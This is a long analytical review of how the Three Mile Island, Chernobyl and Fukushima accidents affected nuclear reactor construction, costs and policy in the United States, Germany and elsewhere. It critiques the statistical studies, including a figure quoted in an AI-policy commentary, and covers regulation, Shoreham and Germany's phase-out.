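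In the combined model the coefficient for Three Mile Island was −0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient for Chernobyl was −0.82. Because the model uses the logarithm of capacity, this coefficient multiplies the capacity countries started each year by *e*^−0.82, or about 0.44, a fall of 56 per cent. Without the accident they would have started more than twice as much capacity a year. Csereklyei misreads the coefficient and concludes that they would have started 82 per cent more.

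Even the corrected figure depends on Csereklyei's modelling choices. In more than half of the observations a country started no reactors, and zero has no logarithm, so she added one megawatt to every figure. Adding a different amount would change the size of the estimated fall. She also picked the durations that fit best, which can make effects look stronger than they are. In her results, Lucens appears to have held back Russian construction until 2005, and Three Mile Island appears to have boosted construction in Sweden, which held a referendum on abandoning nuclear power the year after the accident. Csereklyei calls some of the country results "highly questionable".

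Her estimate of Three Mile Island's effect in the United States needs similar care. It is very large and lasts from 1979 to the end of the data in 2009, so it includes the effect of anything else that kept utilities from building in those 30 years. Adding interest rates and inflation made no difference, but she did not test for spare capacity. Her data also leave out plants that utilities abandoned during construction after the accident. These were the plants the accident affected most directly, and without them American construction before 1979 looks smaller than it was.

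Fuhrmann used a logit model to estimate the probability that a country builds a reactor. He found that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both substantially reduced this probability, especially in democracies and in countries that had not yet invested in nuclear power. Csereklyei may disagree with him about Three Mile Island partly because she measured how much countries built, and nearly all of her 31 countries had nuclear programmes. Most of Fuhrmann's 123 countries had no reactors, so his result depends heavily on countries that never started building them.

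Brutschin and colleagues give a different reason why so few new countries adopted nuclear power. They found that countries were more likely to open a first reactor if they had a large economy, fast-growing electricity demand, a need to import fuel and close ties to a major reactor supplier. Most countries that met these conditions had already adopted nuclear power by the 1980s. Only China, Pakistan and Romania connected a first sizeable reactor to the grid between 1990 and 2010.

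### The delay between orders and openings

Makarin and colleagues report that growth in reactor numbers slowed most sharply after Chernobyl. In their simplest comparison, the average country's fleet grew by 0.3 fewer reactors a year after the accident than before it. The gap widened to 0.6 when they allowed for each country's own trend and to 0.7 when they allowed for income. The slowdown was between 0.7 and 1.2 reactors a year in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors, and between zero and 0.3 in the other 19.

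But grid connections lag well behind orders. Time reported that the average American plant took about seven years to build in 1970 and twelve by 1980. If a plant takes ten to twelve years from order to grid connection, one that opened in 1986 was ordered between 1974 and 1976. An order that Chernobyl prevented in 1986 would have become an operating reactor between 1996 and 1998. We would therefore expect a flat line soon after 1986 from the collapse in orders a decade earlier, even if Chernobyl had never happened.

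The number of operating reactors worldwide rose from 363 in 1985, the year before Chernobyl, to 420 in 1989, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. That growth of about 14 a year was slower than in the early 1980s but faster than the average of about 12 a year over the previous three decades. Growth then almost stopped, and the total had reached only 443 by 2019. In the United States, the number of reactors also kept rising for several years after Chernobyl as utilities finished plants they had ordered before 1974.

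The size of the estimates is another reason to doubt them. Across 34 countries, 0.3 fewer reactors per country each year comes to about ten fewer a year worldwide, and 0.7 comes to more than 20. The world had been adding an average of about 12 a year, so the larger estimate makes sense only if growth would have sped up without Chernobyl. Falling orders and slow-growing demand made that unlikely in the rich democracies.

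Makarin and colleagues also use an outcome that combines reactor openings with closures, and they compare the years before 1986 with all the years since. Reactors that closed because of old age or Fukushima therefore add to the apparent effect of Chernobyl. Allowing for each country's trend doesn't solve this, because a steady trend cannot capture a sudden collapse in orders that reduces the number of new reactors connected to the grid a decade later.

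Chernobyl could have changed the number of operating reactors quickly if governments had closed plants or delayed those that were nearly finished. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the research, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. However, a study by Csereklyei and others, which Brutschin and colleagues review, found that the accidents did not delay construction. Until researchers resolve this disagreement, the evidence on delays is too uncertain to attribute most of the break to them.

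Studies of construction starts have a smaller timing problem, since a start usually follows an order by a few years rather than a decade. The problem still matters for Three Mile Island, because Csereklyei notes that construction starts worldwide had fallen significantly from 1977, two years before the accident. Simply comparing the years before and after 1979 therefore overstates the accident's effect by including part of a decline already under way. This is a reason to treat Fuhrmann's result for Three Mile Island as an upper estimate.

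Csereklyei's result for Chernobyl is more robust. When she added a steady worldwide trend to her model, the estimated fall shrank from 56 to 42 per cent (the coefficient went from −0.82 to −0.54). Part of the apparent effect therefore reflected a longer decline, but a clear drop remained. Oil prices also collapsed around the time of the accident, after Saudi Arabia raised its output. Cheap oil could have made reactors less attractive, but she tested oil prices and found no significant effect.

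The delay biases the study by Brutschin and colleagues in the opposite direction, towards finding too small an effect. Their main outcome was a country's first connection of a reactor to the grid, but they looked for an effect only in the year of each accident and the two years after it. If a government dropped its plans for a reactor in 1987, the effect on grid connections would appear in the late 1990s, long after that period. They also tested construction starts, which reduces the problem, but their finding that accidents played a minor role is still weaker evidence than it first appears.

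### Fossil fuel money and nuclear votes

Makarin and colleagues propose that the slowdown was larger in democracies because companies and unions that depended on fossil fuels took advantage of the public's fear. To test this in the United States, they matched donations from fossil fuel companies to about 37,000 individual votes on nuclear bills in Congress between 1979 and 2014. They then compared how each member voted when receiving more of this money with how the same member voted when receiving less.

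Members voted for nuclear power less often when they received more fossil fuel money, but only after Chernobyl. The change was concentrated in close votes, where 40 to 60 per cent of members voted yes. On 37 bills that directly affected nuclear development, members who received more money were more favourable to nuclear power before the accident, and that difference disappeared afterwards.

The companies' donations also rose relative to those of other firms, by about 40 per cent in the 1986 election cycle, and were about 49 per cent higher over the next decade. Both estimates are imprecise and statistically significant only at the weakest conventional level. After Fukushima, the companies' donations rose again, by about 145 per cent.

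Newspapers that carried twice as much fossil fuel advertising as others before Chernobyl published over 20 per cent more anti-nuclear articles in the months after the accident. Fossil fuel companies had not increased their advertising, so the researchers suggest that editors were protecting revenue they already had.

The evidence from Britain is clearer. Coal miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour MPs, and the miners had lost a year-long strike against a government that wanted to use nuclear power to become less dependent on them. After Chernobyl, the MPs sponsored by these unions each gave about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month, roughly six times the average for all MPs. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such rise. The MPs sponsored by the miners' unions also did not start talking more about health or clean water, which suggests that a general concern for safety was not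 the reason.

These results support the idea that an accident can make existing opponents more active and more effective. They do not explain why American construction stopped, because utilities had placed their last order eight years before Chernobyl. Hostile votes after 1986 could at most have made a recovery harder. The American evidence is also only a correlation, and companies may have given money to members who were already turning against nuclear power.

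Qian found that, among democracies, the slowdown was greater in those with large fossil fuel reserves. Lobbying could explain this, but so could economics, because a country with plenty of coal or gas has a cheap substitute and loses less by giving up reactors.

### The "72 percent decline"

Statistics from this research also appear in debates about AI policy. A 2025 commentary in Just Security reports that Three Mile Island "was associated with a 72 percent decline in nuclear reactor construction globally" and that countries were more than 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl. The commentary does not name the study behind either number.

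Fuhrmann's paper is the most likely source. He found that both accidents had a worldwide effect, and his logit model estimates likelihood, which fits the article's statement that countries became less likely to build after Chernobyl. But the abstract gives no percentages, so the match is unconfirmed. Another possible source is a 2010 study by Gourley and Stulberg, who used a similar model and, according to Brutschin and colleagues, also found significant effects for both accidents.

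If the 72 per cent does come from a model of this kind, the commentary describes it wrongly. The model estimates the chance that a country builds in a given year, so a 72 per cent fall might mean a drop from 5 per cent to 1.4 per cent. It does not mean that the world built 72 per cent fewer reactors. A country that begins one reactor instead of six still counts as building, and a country that never had a programme counts as not building in every year. The estimate would also include some of the decline that began before 1979, and Csereklyei found no worldwide effect of Three Mile Island. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how much construction a single accident can prevent.

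### What each accident can account for

The Three Mile Island accident caused some of the American cancellations after 1979 and part of the extra cost of the plants that utilities finished. It may also have discouraged new orders later in the 1980s, but it does not explain the collapse in orders. Its influence abroad was limited. The clearest foreign case is Sweden, which would not have held a referendum on nuclear power without the accident, according to the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt.

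Chernobyl probably had a larger effect on construction worldwide, though nobody has measured it well. Builders began about 19 reactors a year from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, according to Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023*, but only a handful a year in the 1990s. The decline started before Chernobyl, so the accident can account for only part of it. Csereklyei estimates that Chernobyl had almost no effect on construction starts in the United States, which makes sense because there were no new orders left to stop.

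The effect of Chernobyl differed greatly between countries. Csereklyei estimates that it had worn off in China by 1995, in India by 1999 and in South Korea by 2005, while in Belgium and Germany it lasted at least until 2009, when her data end. The effect did not last longer in countries closer to the plant. France's apparent strong reaction is probably misleading, because the country already got 65 to 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors by the mid-1980s and had little need for more.

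Fuhrmann's and Csereklyei's data end before 2011, so the best evidence on Fukushima is what governments did in the following months. Japan's reactors went offline, most of them for many years, and Germany shut down about 8 gigawatts of capacity. Schneider and Froggatt's *World Nuclear Industry Renaissance or Decline?*, written soon after the accident, reports that China froze new projects and that Switzerland and the Netherlands gave up plans for new reactors. China soon resumed building, but the timing of these decisions makes the accident's role much clearer than in the slowdown of the 1980s.

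Fukushima's effect on plants already under construction is harder to isolate. In 2017 the owners of two unfinished reactors in South Carolina abandoned them after spending $9 billion and completing 64 per cent of the work. Patel attributes the project's delays partly to safety rules that followed Fukushima, but the project had also run far over budget, and its main contractor, Westinghouse, had gone bankrupt earlier that year.

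## How safety rules and local opposition raised the cost of American reactors

The United States has never banned nuclear power. Utilities could have applied to build more reactors throughout the 1980s, but a new plant had become one of the riskiest investments they could make. *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986), an Energy Information Administration study of 75 reactors, reports that those begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about $700 per kilowatt of capacity, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost about $3,100. Both figures include interest and are in 1982 dollars. Safety rules and local opposition caused part of this increase, and to that extent Americans showed restraint without deciding to give up the technology.

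### Two licences for one plant

A utility needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to run it, and it spent most of the project's money between the two. To get the permit, it submitted a preliminary design, and the government held a public hearing. Construction then began while engineers were still finishing the drawings. Once the design was final, the utility applied for the operating licence, and opponents could ask for another hearing. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran this process until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over.

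The two stages suited a young industry because builders could start work before settling every detail of a new design. But a utility could not know which rules the finished plant would have to meet. Residents, environmental groups and states could also join the hearings as interveners, with the right to question witnesses and appeal to the courts.

The backlog of reactors waiting for a construction permit grew from 15 at the end of 1966 to 67 at the end of 1974. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978), which gives these figures, attributes most of the cost increases before 1970 to bottlenecks in licensing, construction and the supply of parts. Interveners played only a minor role in those years.

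That changed in July 1971, when a federal appeals court ruled on Calvert Cliffs, a plant under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. A new law, the National Environmental Policy Act, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC had read the law narrowly. Its hearing boards ignored environmental questions unless someone raised them, and they accepted other agencies' word on water pollution. The court told the AEC to assess each plant's environmental effects itself, including those of plants already under construction. Licensing nearly stopped for about a year and a half while the AEC rewrote its procedures. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites an estimate that the ruling affected 88 reactors.

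The Calvert Cliffs case had little to do with accidents. One of the main complaints was that the plant would discharge warm water into the bay. People who feared reactors could fight them through the new reviews, but the delay came from a general environmental law that also covered dams and motorways.

Montgomery and Quirk conclude that interveners' influence on licensing was the main cause of cost increases after 1970, through environmental and antitrust reviews and stricter safety standards. They published this 14 months before Three Mile Island, so the accident could not have influenced their conclusion. They relied on a narrative history because they thought the data too poor for a reliable statistical model, so their ranking of the causes is an informed judgement.

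### Changing plants halfway through

A backfit is a change that regulators require to a plant because of a safety rule made after they approved its design. Opportunities for backfits multiplied in the 1970s as regulators issued more guides to acceptable design and construction. Pielke cites the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, who counted 21 AEC guides in 1971 and 143 NRC guides in 1978. The guides were not strictly binding, but a utility that departed from one had to show that its method was as safe.

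A new rule costs much more when the plant is half built. If the regulator decides that pipes must withstand a stronger earthquake, engineers have to recalculate the loads and design heavier supports, and workers have to remove the supports already installed. The new supports may block the planned route of some cables, which then have to be rerouted. Meanwhile, the utility keeps paying its supervisors and its lenders. Even small changes were slow. Touran (2020), in *Economics of nuclear power*, describes how electricians could normally adjust a cable's route on the spot, but at a nuclear plant they had to send the change back to an engineer for new drawings, review and inspection.

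Some backfits corrected serious faults. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry began when a worker used a candle to look for air leaks and ignited foam around the cables. The fire disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment because cables for main and backup systems ran close together. The NRC later made utilities separate or shield such cables.

Touran also reports a 1985 estimate that retrofits raised capital costs by about 28 per cent on average. Three Mile Island accounted for 12 per cent of the retrofit spending and other regulation for 50 per cent. Utilities chose to spend the other 38 per cent to improve how their plants ran. On these figures, retrofits prompted by the accident added only about 3 per cent to a plant's capital cost. But counting only the physical changes leaves out much of the delay and disruption they caused.

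In 1970 the AEC introduced a test that required backfits to provide substantial extra protection, but regulators seldom applied it formally. The NRC adopted a rule requiring it to weigh most backfits' costs against their benefits only in 1985, after utilities had finished or abandoned most of their projects.

### The rules after Three Mile Island

Some of the rules that followed Three Mile Island were hard to object to. Before the accident, a reactor operator needed only a high-school education, two years' experience in power plants and a score of 70 per cent in the licensing exam, according to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*. Training covered routine work and minor faults but did little to prepare operators for an emergency. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year after the accident, then required better training, clearer control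 rooms and new instruments.

The NRC also expanded its checks on construction, requiring builders to document that their work met safety standards and stationing inspectors at the sites. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) measured how much steel and concrete workers installed per hour. The rate at nuclear sites dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980. Over the whole study period, it fell five to six times as fast as in the construction industry generally.

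An emergency planning rule that the NRC adopted in 1980 had the greatest political effect. The NRC would license a plant only if it found "reasonable assurance" that people nearby could be protected in an accident. This required plans to shelter or evacuate everyone within about 10 miles and to deal with contaminated food within about 50 miles.

Federal law left radiation safety to the NRC, so states and counties could not reject a reactor as unsafe. But they controlled the police, roads, schools and shelters that an evacuation would need, and the NRC could not force them to take part. The rule therefore gave them a new way to stop or delay a reactor after the utility had already paid for it.

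### Shoreham

In the mid-1960s, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced the Shoreham plant, about 60 miles east of Manhattan, and expected to spend about $75 million on it. The company then enlarged the design by half, and local opponents kept the hearings on the construction permit going until 1973. Design changes, new rules and poor productivity at the site pushed the estimate above $1 billion before the accident at Three Mile Island.

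After the accident, opponents concentrated on evacuation. Long Island is narrow and has no bridges at its eastern end, so people east of the plant would have had to drive past it to escape. In February 1983 the Suffolk County legislature voted 15 to 1 that no plan could protect residents and refused to adopt one. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. LILCO wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic, but a New York court ruled in 1985 that a private company had no authority to do this.

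LILCO finished the plant in 1984, and the NRC allowed it to run at up to 5 per cent of full power the following year. The company also caused some of its own problems. In a comment on Pielke's article, a reader who claims to have been the NRC's project manager for Shoreham recalls that LILCO had to house three new emergency generators in a new building because the original manufacturer had ignored quality rules. The same reader thinks Cuomo refused to take part in planning because he wanted votes near the plant, which may be true but can't be verified.

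The NRC eventually granted Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989. By then LILCO had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar and never to run it, in return for permission to raise its electricity prices. The plant had cost more than $5 billion, and LILCO's customers paid for most of it.

Similar opposition delayed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire but did not stop it. Massachusetts, whose border is within ten miles of the plant, refused to plan for an evacuation. The owners finished the reactor in 1986. In 1987 the NRC changed its rule so that it could judge a utility's own plan on the assumption that officials who refused to plan would still do their best in a real emergency. The largest owner went bankrupt in 1988 while waiting for a licence, but Seabrook received its full-power licence in 1990 and still runs. The contrast with Shoreham suggests that local refusal stopped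 that plant only because the state was also willing to take it over and compensate the company.

### State moratoriums

Several states restricted new plants by law. They could not regulate radiation safety, so many justified the restrictions by citing the lack of a permanent storage site for radioactive waste or the cost to customers. In 1983 the US Supreme Court accepted the economic argument and upheld one such law in California.

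Montana's voters decided in 1978 to require approval by referendum for any new nuclear plant. Oregon's voters did the same in 1980 and also required a federal repository for nuclear waste. Wisconsin passed its restrictions in 1983, Illinois in 1987 and Minnesota in 1994. Four of these five laws came after American utilities had placed their last reactor order of the period, so the laws can have blocked few reactors, if any, at the time and mattered more as obstacles to a later revival.

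### What a delay costs

By 1980 lawsuits and regulations had stretched the time needed to open a new plant to as long as 15 years, according to Time's *The crippling legacy of the accident at Three Mile Island*. Throughout that time the utility paid interest on everything it had spent. Analysts separate this interest from the overnight cost, which is what the plant would cost if it were built instantly.

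Suppose the utility spends the same amount at the end of each year for *n* years and pays interest at a yearly rate *r*. The money from the first year collects interest for *n* − 1 years, the money from the second year for *n* − 2, and the last payment collects none. Adding these up gives:

total cost ÷ overnight cost = ((1 + *r*)^*n* − 1) ÷ (*r* × *n*)

At 10 per cent interest, a seven-year build costs 1.36 times the overnight cost and a twelve-year build costs 1.78 times. The table gives the multiples at other rates.

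| Interest rate | Seven-year build | Twelve-year build | Increase from the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.16 | 1.33 | 14% |
| 10% | 1.36 | 1.78 | 31% |
| 15% | 1.58 | 2.42 | 53% |

For a plant with an overnight cost of $2 billion, the five extra years at 10 per cent interest add about $850 million, even if the plant's design doesn't change.

This assumes that the delay spreads the spending evenly over twelve years. A delay at the end adds more to the cost. If the utility finishes building in seven years and then waits five more for a licence, it pays interest on the full amount throughout the wait, and the total rises to 2.18 times the overnight cost. Shoreham's owner was in this position from 1984. These interest charges explain why opponents could do so much damage at the operating-licence stage, and why utilities considering a new order had reason to fear them.

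High inflation made delay cheaper in the 1970s than headline interest rates imply. A utility that borrows at 10 per cent while prices rise by 8 per cent pays a real interest rate of just under 2 per cent. At that rate, a twelve-year build costs 1.11 times the overnight cost in constant dollars. The Energy Information Administration found that real interest rates on reactor construction were negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981, then rose steeply, which made delay much more expensive for plants still unfinished in the early 1980s.

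Partly for this reason, interest explains less of the increase in real costs than one might expect. Of the $2,400 per kilowatt increase in the agency's study, about $1,800 came from using more land, labour, materials and equipment, and the other $600 came from financing and from prices that rose faster than general inflation. Plants that took longer to build had higher overnight costs, but the agency treated a long build as a sign of factors it could not measure directly, such as design changes, retrofits and unproductive labour. It did not conclude that the time itself raised costs.

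### Whether the accident caused the jump in costs

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compiled overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much faster in the United States than in most of the others, and in some countries and periods they fell. The researchers concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive, which would leave national policies and events to explain the American increase.

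Pielke reports from their study that reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build. He attributes the whole difference to changes that regulators imposed during construction.

That probably overstates the accident's effect, because the comparison sorts reactors by when they were finished. Of two reactors that utilities started in 1970, one that went smoothly might have opened in 1977 and counted as "before", while one with a bad contractor might have opened in 1982 and counted as "after". The second would make the accident look costly even if the accident had not affected it. Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, identifies the same problem in studies of Calvert Cliffs and therefore groups reactors by when construction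 began.

Costs were also rising before Three Mile Island. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, construction costs nearly tripled, rising by 190 per cent, across the 48 reactors that utilities started from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident.

Two groups of critics published replies to the 2016 study. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object that overnight costs leave out interest, and that nobody had independently audited the figures for South Korea, the clearest example of falling costs. They agree that the accident raised costs through new rules and longer construction, but warn against overstating its role.

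Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, note that the original study itself reported that interest made up an average of 46 per cent of the upfront cost of an American reactor. The formula above gives that share for a build of between 12 and 13 years at 10 per cent interest. Their own research found that nuclear projects cost an average of 117 per cent more than planned, compared with 71 per cent for hydroelectric dams and 13 per cent for plants burning fuels such as coal and gas. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip, who conducted the original study, replied in *Apples and oranges* (2017) that a plant can cost more than its owner predicted without costing more than the plant before it, and that their critics had confused the two.

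Much of this argument is between people answering different questions. Overnight cost, which excludes interest, better measures how much extra work the safety rules created. But utilities had to pay the interest too, so total cost better explains why they stopped building.

### Where the extra money went

Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of one standard Westinghouse design into 61 categories to find out why it rose between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase. The reactor model stayed the same, so most of the extra cost came from organising and checking construction.

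Pielke links these indirect costs largely to regulation, which certainly contributed. The energy department's explanation in 1988 included the spread of safety rules, constant redesign and managers' preoccupation with inspections. But indirect costs also rise when a project is badly run. Surveys of workers found them unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, overcrowded work areas and clashes between crews. Changes to the rules caused only part of this disorder.

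The researchers modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, and attribute about 30 per cent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 directly to safety checks that interfered with construction. Safety rules may account for a different share of the cost increase for whole reactors, because the building makes up just 3 or 4 per cent of a plant's cost and most of its increase came after 1987, with a new design. The 30 per cent also excludes redesign, which the researchers put in a separate category although safety was one of its aims.

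### Local politics

Benson tested whether local politics affected costs by comparing 111 nuclear plants and 116 coal plants across American states. Nuclear plants had a 21 per cent higher overnight cost and took 8 per cent longer to build in states whose policies were one standard deviation more liberal, which is roughly the gap between an average state and a clearly liberal one. For coal plants, the difference in cost was about 3 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. Nuclear costs were also higher where more people thought the government spent too little on the environment.

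High wages or expensive land in liberal states should raise the cost of coal plants as well as nuclear ones, which makes coal plants a useful comparison. If only nuclear plants cost more there, opposition to nuclear power is a plausible reason. Benson suggests that local officials can delay a project or push its owner towards a more cautious design. They have a strong incentive to do this because their voters live with the risk, while most of the electricity goes elsewhere.

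The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it appears. The estimate for coal is so imprecise that the true value could be close to the one for nuclear power. The two estimates differ by 0.155 on Benson's logarithmic scale, with a standard error of about 0.12 if they are independent, so the difference is not statistically significant. The evidence of a difference is a little stronger for another of his measures, how liberal a state's citizens were. Benson had no direct measure of opposition to individual plants, and the number of environmental groups in a state made no detectable difference. The coal plants he studied were also all finished by the late 1970s, while many of the nuclear plants were still under construction in the 1980s.

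Diablo Canyon in California shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of opposition. Benson describes record crowds of protesters, objections about earthquakes and a delay of about ten years. But in 1981 the owner discovered that its engineers had designed earthquake supports from the wrong diagrams, and the NRC suspended the plant's licence. Opponents had been right to worry about the earthquake work, and the company had to pay to correct its own mistake.

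### Weak demand and poor management

Utilities sometimes wanted delays. When demand for electricity slowed after 1973, a company with too much capacity could save money in the short term by postponing work on a reactor. Montgomery and Quirk found that such suspensions, along with trouble raising money, contributed to the longer construction times of the mid-1970s. In *Nuclear construction lead times*, the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, put more blame on the regulatory process. Its members had an interest in that conclusion, though it may still be right for many plants.

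Management greatly affected costs. Touran notes that contractors had little reason to work efficiently because many contracts paid their costs plus a fee. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities that managed construction themselves had lower costs and learned from experience, while others did not. In Washington State, a public power agency with little experience of large projects started five reactors from three manufacturers at almost the same time. It defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983 and finished only one of the reactors.

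St Lucie 2 in Florida shows that a capable owner could keep costs down under the same national rules. Construction began in 1977, so the plant was still unfinished when new requirements arrived in 1979 and 1980, yet it took only six years to build. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, the Breakthrough Institute's summary of its 2016 study, puts the cost at $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Pielke puts the most expensive plants of the period at nearly $11,000. The owner of St Lucie 2 had already built a similar reactor next door, an advantage few others had, but the rules alone clearly did not make $11,000 unavoidable.

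### How much of the increase came from fear

American reactor costs had been climbing for a decade before the accident at Three Mile Island, and utilities had already stopped ordering reactors. Reactors that utilities began in 1966 and 1967 cost twice the original estimates, according to government figures in WISE International's *The vexing history of nuclear reactor costs*, and most of them were running well before the accident. This timing does not fit Nordhaus's argument in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that costs soared because of delays after Three Mile Island and that the United States stopped building reactors as a result.

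Early prices exaggerate the increase somewhat because manufacturers sold 13 plants at fixed prices between 1962 and 1966 and absorbed large losses to win customers. Montgomery and Quirk therefore warn against comparisons with the plants that opened between 1968 and 1971. But the average reported cost still rose from $217 per kilowatt in 1972 to $560 in 1976. General prices rose by about a third over those four years, so the real cost nearly doubled.

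Because nuclear fuel is cheap, a reactor could cost 1.2 to 1.4 times as much to build as a coal plant and still produce electricity at the same price. Multinational Monitor (1986) reports that this ratio rose from just over 1.0 at the start of the 1970s to more than 1.5 at the end, even when the cost of coal plants included new pollution controls. For plants finished in the 1980s, it was between 2.0 and 2.5. The average reactor had therefore lost its advantage over coal by about the time of the Three Mile Island accident, before the new rules could have had much effect.

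About half of the proportional increase in overnight costs came before Three Mile Island. Costs nearly tripled among reactors finished by the time of the accident, and the median for later reactors was almost three times that of the earlier group. Most of the dollar increase came after the accident because costs were already higher by then. Part of that later increase continued the earlier trend, so the accident caused less than half of the proportional rise.

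Safety regulation as a whole probably caused between a third and two-thirds of the increase in real costs. This is a rough judgement from two partial measures: the 30 per cent that Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute to safety checks on one building, and the 62 per cent of retrofit spending that was due to regulators in Touran's figures. Public fear caused a smaller share, which no study has isolated. Some rules, such as those on cables after Browns Ferry, corrected faults that engineers would have wanted to fix even without public fear.

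Fear had its clearest effect late in a project, when opponents could keep a finished plant idle. This happened at only a few plants, so it explains little of the average increase in cost, but it changed the risk for every utility considering a new plant. After Shoreham, even a utility that hired better managers and chose a proven design had to consider whether its neighbours would let it open the plant.

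## How Germany, Italy and Sweden decided to give up nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power in Germany, Sweden and Italy won national decisions to end it. Opponents in the United States could delay reactors and occasionally keep a finished one idle, but they never won such a decision. The German campaign took almost half a century, from a site occupation in 1975 to the closure of the last three reactors in 2023, and the government reversed its policy twice during that time.

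### From Wyhl to the Bundestag

Every large West German party supported nuclear power at first. The Social Democrats (SPD), the main party of the left, wrote in their 1959 programme that the atom could free people from anxiety and make them prosperous. Utilities built 32 commercial reactors between 1962 and 1989, according to *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (2013) by Winter, a law professor who has also acted as counsel in nuclear cases.

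Opposition began where utilities wanted to build. At Wyhl, a small town in the wine country of Baden-Württemberg, growers feared that steam from the cooling towers would change the local climate. Accidents became the main issue only as residents learned more about reactors (Kersten, Uekoetter and Vogt 2012, *Europe After Fukushima*). Earthworks started on 17 February 1975, and local people occupied the site the next day. Police dragged farmers and their wives away through the mud, and pictures of this won them support across the country. The protesters returned and held the site for nine months.

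*Understanding the German Nuclear Exit*, published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is affiliated with the Green party, reports that a court in Freiburg suspended construction that March and that the developers then abandoned the plant. According to Winter, however, higher courts overruled the Freiburg judges, and the top administrative court upheld the plant's licence in December 1985. The reactor remained unbuilt because the state government, facing continued protest, refused to issue the remaining permits.

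German states issue nuclear licences under federal law, usually in several steps. Each step was a veto point, where a court, an authority or a vote could stop or delay a project. North Rhine-Westphalia used one of these steps to block a finished reactor at Kalkar, a "fast breeder" designed to make more fuel than it consumed. Other states run by the SPD demanded so much paperwork that permits took years, until the federal environment minister ordered them to speed up, a power the Constitutional Court upheld in 1990.

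Protest alone often failed. About 30,000 people marched on the Brokdorf site near Hamburg in 1976, and construction stopped the following year. *The fall of German nuclear power* (Mecklin, 2013) reports that when construction was due to restart in 1981, 100,000 protesters faced more than 10,000 police. Winter puts the crowd at about 50,000. The plant opened in 1986 despite the protests.

Weak demand helped the protesters, as it had in the United States. By the 1980s German utilities realised that they had planned far more reactors than they needed, so they had little reason to fight for the extra ones. Kersten and colleagues conclude that the protesters saved the utilities a great deal of money.

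Activists from the anti-nuclear movement founded their own party, the Greens, in 1980. Germany elects its parliament, the Bundestag, by proportional representation, with a threshold of 5 per cent of the vote, and the Greens passed it in 1983 with 5.6 per cent. The next year they introduced a bill to close every nuclear installation immediately, but the other parties voted it down.

Chernobyl ended the agreement between West Germany's large parties on nuclear power. In August 1986, four months after the accident, the SPD voted at its Nuremberg congress to give up nuclear power within ten years. The party was in opposition and was competing with the Greens for younger voters. From then on the left opposed nuclear power and the right supported it, so it remained an election issue long after news coverage of the fallout ended.

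The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Free Democrats (FDP) governed until 1998, so the SPD's new policy did not immediately change the law. But no commercial reactor opened after 1989. After reunification in 1990, the authorities shut the East German reactors, and nobody seriously proposed a new reactor anywhere in the country.

### The 2000 agreement and the 2002 law

In Germany, the Greens won 6.7 per cent of the vote in 1998, but the SPD needed them to govern. Their coalition agreement promised a "comprehensive and irreversible" exit from nuclear power. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder wanted the utilities to agree first, partly to avoid compensation claims. The two sides reached a deal in June 2000 after more than a year of negotiation, and parliament made it law in April 2002.

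The law banned new reactors and gave each existing one a quota of electricity it could still produce before it had to close. Negotiators based the quotas on a working life of about 32 years, which they thought long enough for an owner to recover its investment and make a reasonable profit. Owners could transfer quotas from old plants to newer ones.

The law therefore set no closing date. People usually give 2021 or 2022 as the end point because the newest reactors had started in 1988 and 1989, and 32 years later would be 2020 or 2021. An owner could postpone a plant's closure by running it less or by moving quotas between plants. Anti-nuclear campaigners protested that the timetable was much too slow.

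Germany closed two small reactors, in 2003 and 2005. Four years before Fukushima, most Germans already supported a phase-out and disagreed mainly about its speed. In a January 2007 poll reported by the University of Texas at Austin (2014), 47 per cent supported the shorter phase-out that the SPD and Greens wanted, 31 per cent preferred a longer one and 17 per cent wanted to cancel the phase-out.

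### The extension and its cancellation

Angela Merkel, the CDU leader and a physicist by training, disagreed with the policy. In 2006 she said she would "always consider it absurd" to shut down safe nuclear plants that emit no carbon dioxide, according to DW's *Fukushima triggered Germany's nuclear phaseout* (2021). But she was governing with the SPD, and the 2002 law stayed in place.

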